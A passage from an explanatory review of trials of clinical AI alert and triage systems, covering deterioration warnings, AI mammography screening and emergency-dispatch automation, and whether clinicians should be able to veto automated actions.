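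*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) randomized 74 hospital units to show the system's icon or not and analysed 60,893 stays. The hospitals did not change their rules for calling for help. NEJM Journal Watch reports published mortality of 0.55% with the icon and 0.95% without, or one death prevented for every 250 patients. In the 2024 preprint, the adjusted risk of death was 36% lower with the icon, and unplanned transfers to intensive care were 25% more likely. Rossetti and colleagues suggest that earlier transfers gave doctors time to change the course of the illness.

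The icon may have worked because it gave doctors new information. A nurse who checks a patient every half hour is already worried, but the doctor may not know it. The model's score overlaps heavily with the nurse's judgement and much less with the doctor's.

The mortality result has a weakness, however, because the preprint's analysis followed each patient only to the first event and so did not count deaths after sepsis, a cardiac arrest or an unplanned transfer. The published rates match the preprint's 181 and 265 deaths, so they seem to omit these later deaths too. The adjusted ratios imply about 100 fewer deaths with the icon and about 100 more transfers. If a fifth of those extra transferred patients later died, the benefit would shrink from about 100 fewer deaths to about 80. Uncounted deaths after sepsis could increase or reduce the benefit.

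The trial also excluded patients who had a do-not-resuscitate order before any event. If the icon led doctors to discuss such orders sooner, the trial would have excluded more dying patients from the icon group, making the icon look more effective than it was.

| Study | Who receives the alert | Expected response | Comparison | Deaths with and without the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escobar and colleagues | Remote nurse, then rapid-response nurse | Structured assessment, with checks on compliance | Hospitals yet to start | 15.8% and 20.4% |
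| Gallo and colleagues | Patient's nurse and doctor | Discussion with a checklist | Patients just below the threshold | No clear difference |
| Rutgers Health | Rapid response team | Team assesses patient | Before and after | 18.6% and 23.1% |
| Kollef and colleagues | Rapid-response nurse | Response within 20 minutes | Randomized patients | 7.3% and 7.7% |
| Rossetti and colleagues | Whole care team | None | Randomized units | 0.55% and 0.95% |

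#### Other tests of optional alerts

Two randomized trials of warning doctors about a patient's risk of dying also had different results. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports a trial with 39 physicians and 15,965 patients, in which an AI read heart tracings and flagged patients at high risk. The alerts reduced deaths, the trial's primary outcome. In the REVEAL-HF trial, doctors treating heart failure saw each patient's 12-month risk of death, but this had no effect on treatment or outcomes, according to MDedge's *EHRs have no impact on inpatient heart failure clinical choices or outcomes*. A plausible reason for the difference is that a heart tracing can reveal danger in a patient who seems well, whereas doctors already know that patients in hospital with heart failure are at risk.

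Some studies try to measure the value of responding by comparing patients whose alerts led to action with those whose alerts didn't. In *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, staff reassessed or treated 48.4% of 2,906 flagged patients within 24 hours. Of the patients they reassessed or treated, 1.06% had a cardiac arrest on the ward, compared with 2.07% of the other flagged patients. Staff chose whom to reassess, so this comparison has the same problem as the TREWS sepsis study. A protocol by Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*, describes a randomized trial of such a system in several hospitals, which could avoid this problem.

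*A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2026) used a design that can separate the effect of a risk display from that of other changes in a hospital. According to the trial's registry entry on MedPath, clusters of three to five beds had either the display or ordinary monitoring for two months at a time, in random order, so other changes on the ward would affect both kinds of bed. Staff also discussed the scores of patients in the display beds on daily rounds, which ensured that someone considered them without dictating a response. However, the same staff may care for patients in both kinds of bed and carry extra vigilance from the display beds to the others.

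No trial has used one model and randomly varied only whether staff must respond to its alerts. Until one does, the best reading of these results is that requiring a response ensures somebody looks at the patient. That helps only if nobody would otherwise have looked soon enough and looking leads to better treatment.

### Dividing cases instead of sharing them

All of these systems give a clinician both the patient and the model's opinion. An alternative is to let the model decide the cases it handles well and leave the rest to clinicians, who then don't have to weigh its advice. The accuracy of the whole is:

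Overall accuracy = (share decided by the AI × its accuracy on those cases) + (share decided by clinicians × their accuracy on those cases)

In the following invented example, the model is confident about 70% of scans.

| Scans | AI accuracy | Clinician accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI confident (70%) | 97% | 95% |
| AI uncertain (30%) | 72% | 82% |
| All | 89.5% | 91.1% |

If the AI decides the scans it is confident about and clinicians decide the others, overall accuracy is 92.5%, which is better than either alone. This synergy doesn't depend on clinicians' ability to tell good advice from bad, but it does require knowing where each side is stronger, and that takes records of past cases with the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the correct answer.

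CoDoC, a system that Google researchers described in 2023, learns a deferral rule from such records. In a test on past British mammograms, it produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual two readers while missing no more cancers, and it cut clinicians' workload by 66%. The test was a simulation, so it could not show how radiologists would behave if they saw only the difficult scans. A rule learned in one hospital may also fail in another with different scanners or patients.

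#### Mammography screening

Breast screening has the strongest randomized evidence for dividing work by risk. In much of Europe, two radiologists read every mammogram. Sweden's MASAI trial randomized more than 100,000 women to this standard or to a system in which an AI first gave each mammogram a risk score. In the AI group, one radiologist read every mammogram, and a second read only the minority with the highest scores.

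Readings fell by 44%. Radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in a control group of almost equal size. The trial's main results, published in 2026, concern interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next appointment. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18). This met the trial's standard for being no worse, but did not establish that AI reduced interval cancers. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

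Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other extra detections may be cancers that the next screening would have found, and some may never have caused harm. Longer follow-up could show how many there are of each.

MASAI also does not isolate the effect of dividing the work, because radiologists could see the AI's risk scores and its marks on suspicious areas. They may have found more cancers because of the marks, the second reading of high-risk scans, or both.

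Work on emergency calls is harder to divide between software and staff. A mammogram is complete when it arrives and can wait for a second reader, but a call keeps changing, and a dispatcher has to answer it whatever the model calculates. The software could still take over a later task.

### Automating a step after recognition

In Denmark, dispatchers can alert volunteers near a suspected cardiac arrest to give CPR or fetch a defibrillator, which can restart a normal heartbeat with an electric shock. Hildebrandt (2026), in *Study reveals major differences in emergency dispatch of community first responders*, describes a study of the Capital Region, which includes Copenhagen, from 2017 to 2023. Dispatchers alerted volunteers in 2,486 (57%) of the 4,320 suspected arrests that met the criteria. They already suspected an arrest in the other 43%, so better detection would not have closed the gap.

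Some of the omissions were probably sensible. A dispatcher may decide against an alert because an ambulance is almost there, or because bystanders are giving CPR and have a defibrillator. The records don't include these circumstances. Among patients over 80, dispatchers alerted volunteers for 59.3% of men and 45.5% of women, a difference that surprised the staff. Women's symptoms may take longer to recognise, so the ambulance is already close by then.

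The service has since made the activation button easier to reach and discussed the criteria with dispatchers. These changes left the decision with the dispatcher, and activations have risen.

In Sweden, Fredman and Byrsell report in *From manual routines to life-saving automation*, software now dispatches ambulances to most of the highest-priority emergencies as soon as a dispatcher has assessed and prioritised the call. Dispatch takes under two seconds instead of 20 to 30. A 2024 pilot in three regions also alerted volunteers automatically. Fredman works for the company behind the volunteer system and Byrsell for the emergency operator, and they report faster dispatch but no effect on survival. The dispatcher still has to recognise the emergency, so the software can't catch a cardiac arrest that the dispatcher has missed.

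Software could also coach the caller. In a 2026 simulation based on recordings of real American emergency calls, ChatCPR, an AI developed at the University of California, San Diego, scored 15 percentage points higher than human dispatchers on the basic steps of CPR instruction and 36 points higher on the advanced ones. Instruction was a larger gap than recognition in Copenhagen, where dispatchers in the alert group recognised 90 arrests without starting instructions. But the simulation scores do not measure whether frightened callers would follow the instructions, or follow them sooner.

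#### Faster help without better survival

The HeartRunner trial shows why improving one step of the response may not benefit the patient. In the Capital Region of Denmark, researchers randomly decided whether to alert volunteers to a suspected cardiac arrest. The European Society of Cardiology (2026) reports results for 2,060 arrests, grouped by how soon a volunteer could arrive.

| Estimated volunteer arrival | 30-day survival with volunteers alerted | 30-day survival without |
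|---|---|---|
| Under 3 minutes | 15% | 17% |
| 3 to 9 minutes | 13% | 14% |

Both differences could be due to chance. Yet when volunteers were three to nine minutes away, alerting them raised the share of patients who received bystander CPR from 75% to 86%, and the share who received bystander defibrillation from 6% to 14%. Fredrik Folke, who led the trial, points out that ambulances arrived in about seven minutes, which left the volunteers little time to help.

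The trial could also have missed a small benefit. The generous assumption used earlier for the Copenhagen alerts was that CPR raises survival by 12.5 percentage points. If so, giving CPR to another 11% of patients would raise overall survival by only 1.4 points. With 2,060 patients, the trial's margin of error is about three points either way. The results make a large benefit unlikely in a city with fast ambulances, but they are weak evidence about rural areas, where volunteers may arrive long before the ambulance.

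For the same reason, alerting volunteers to all the eligible arrests in the Capital Region might save few lives. Before automating one step, a service should estimate the value of the step that follows.

### Should clinicians be able to veto an alert?

Supporters of automatic action can point out that people dismiss correct alerts. Copenhagen's dispatchers missed 22 cardiac arrests despite an alert on the screen, and in the Kenyan trial, reviewers judged most of the officers' decisions about red alerts unjustified. Training and explanations have not reliably fixed this. If the software acts by itself, a tired or overconfident clinician can't block the response, and treatment depends less on who is on duty.

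In the Kaiser and RWJBarnabas systems, ward staff can't stop an alert from reaching the people who respond to it, but a doctor still decides on treatment. This makes sense when an assessment takes few resources and treatment can do harm.

The first reason to keep the veto is staff time. A commentary on a study of automated deterioration alerts, *Effects of a Rapid Response System Driven by Real-time Automated Clinical Alerts*, gives PPVs of only 15.2% and 10.4% and concludes that the alerts did not seem to justify the time and resources they diverted. A nurse who is assessing a stable patient is unavailable to a sicker one. This does not always harm other patients, since Escobar and colleagues found no rise in mortality among patients without alerts. But those hospitals had nurses free to respond. In an ambulance service with no spare vehicles, automatically sending one to a false alert delays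 help for someone else.

A veto also limits the damage from unanticipated errors. Copenhagen's model flagged about 11 of the roughly 460 calls the centre received each day. Suppose a faulty software update made it flag 10% of all calls. With automatic dispatch, the centre would send about 46 responses a day until someone noticed the fault, whereas dispatchers with a veto would probably stop most of them on the first morning. Dispatchers make mistakes too, but they rarely all start making the same one on the same day. This protection weakens if they stop forming their own judgement and accept whatever the software proposes.

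The choice does not have to be the same for every action. Alerting a volunteer uses fewer scarce resources than sending a physician-staffed vehicle, so it can be worth doing automatically at a lower probability. A service could also send help automatically unless the dispatcher cancels it within a few seconds. Help would then go out even if the dispatcher overlooked the alert, whereas in the Copenhagen trial an overlooked alert had no effect. Dispatchers might cancel out of habit, however, because most alerts would still be false. A trial of this arrangement would have to record what happened to the patient after each cancelled alert. Dispatchers would need the same information to learn when cancelling is a mistake.
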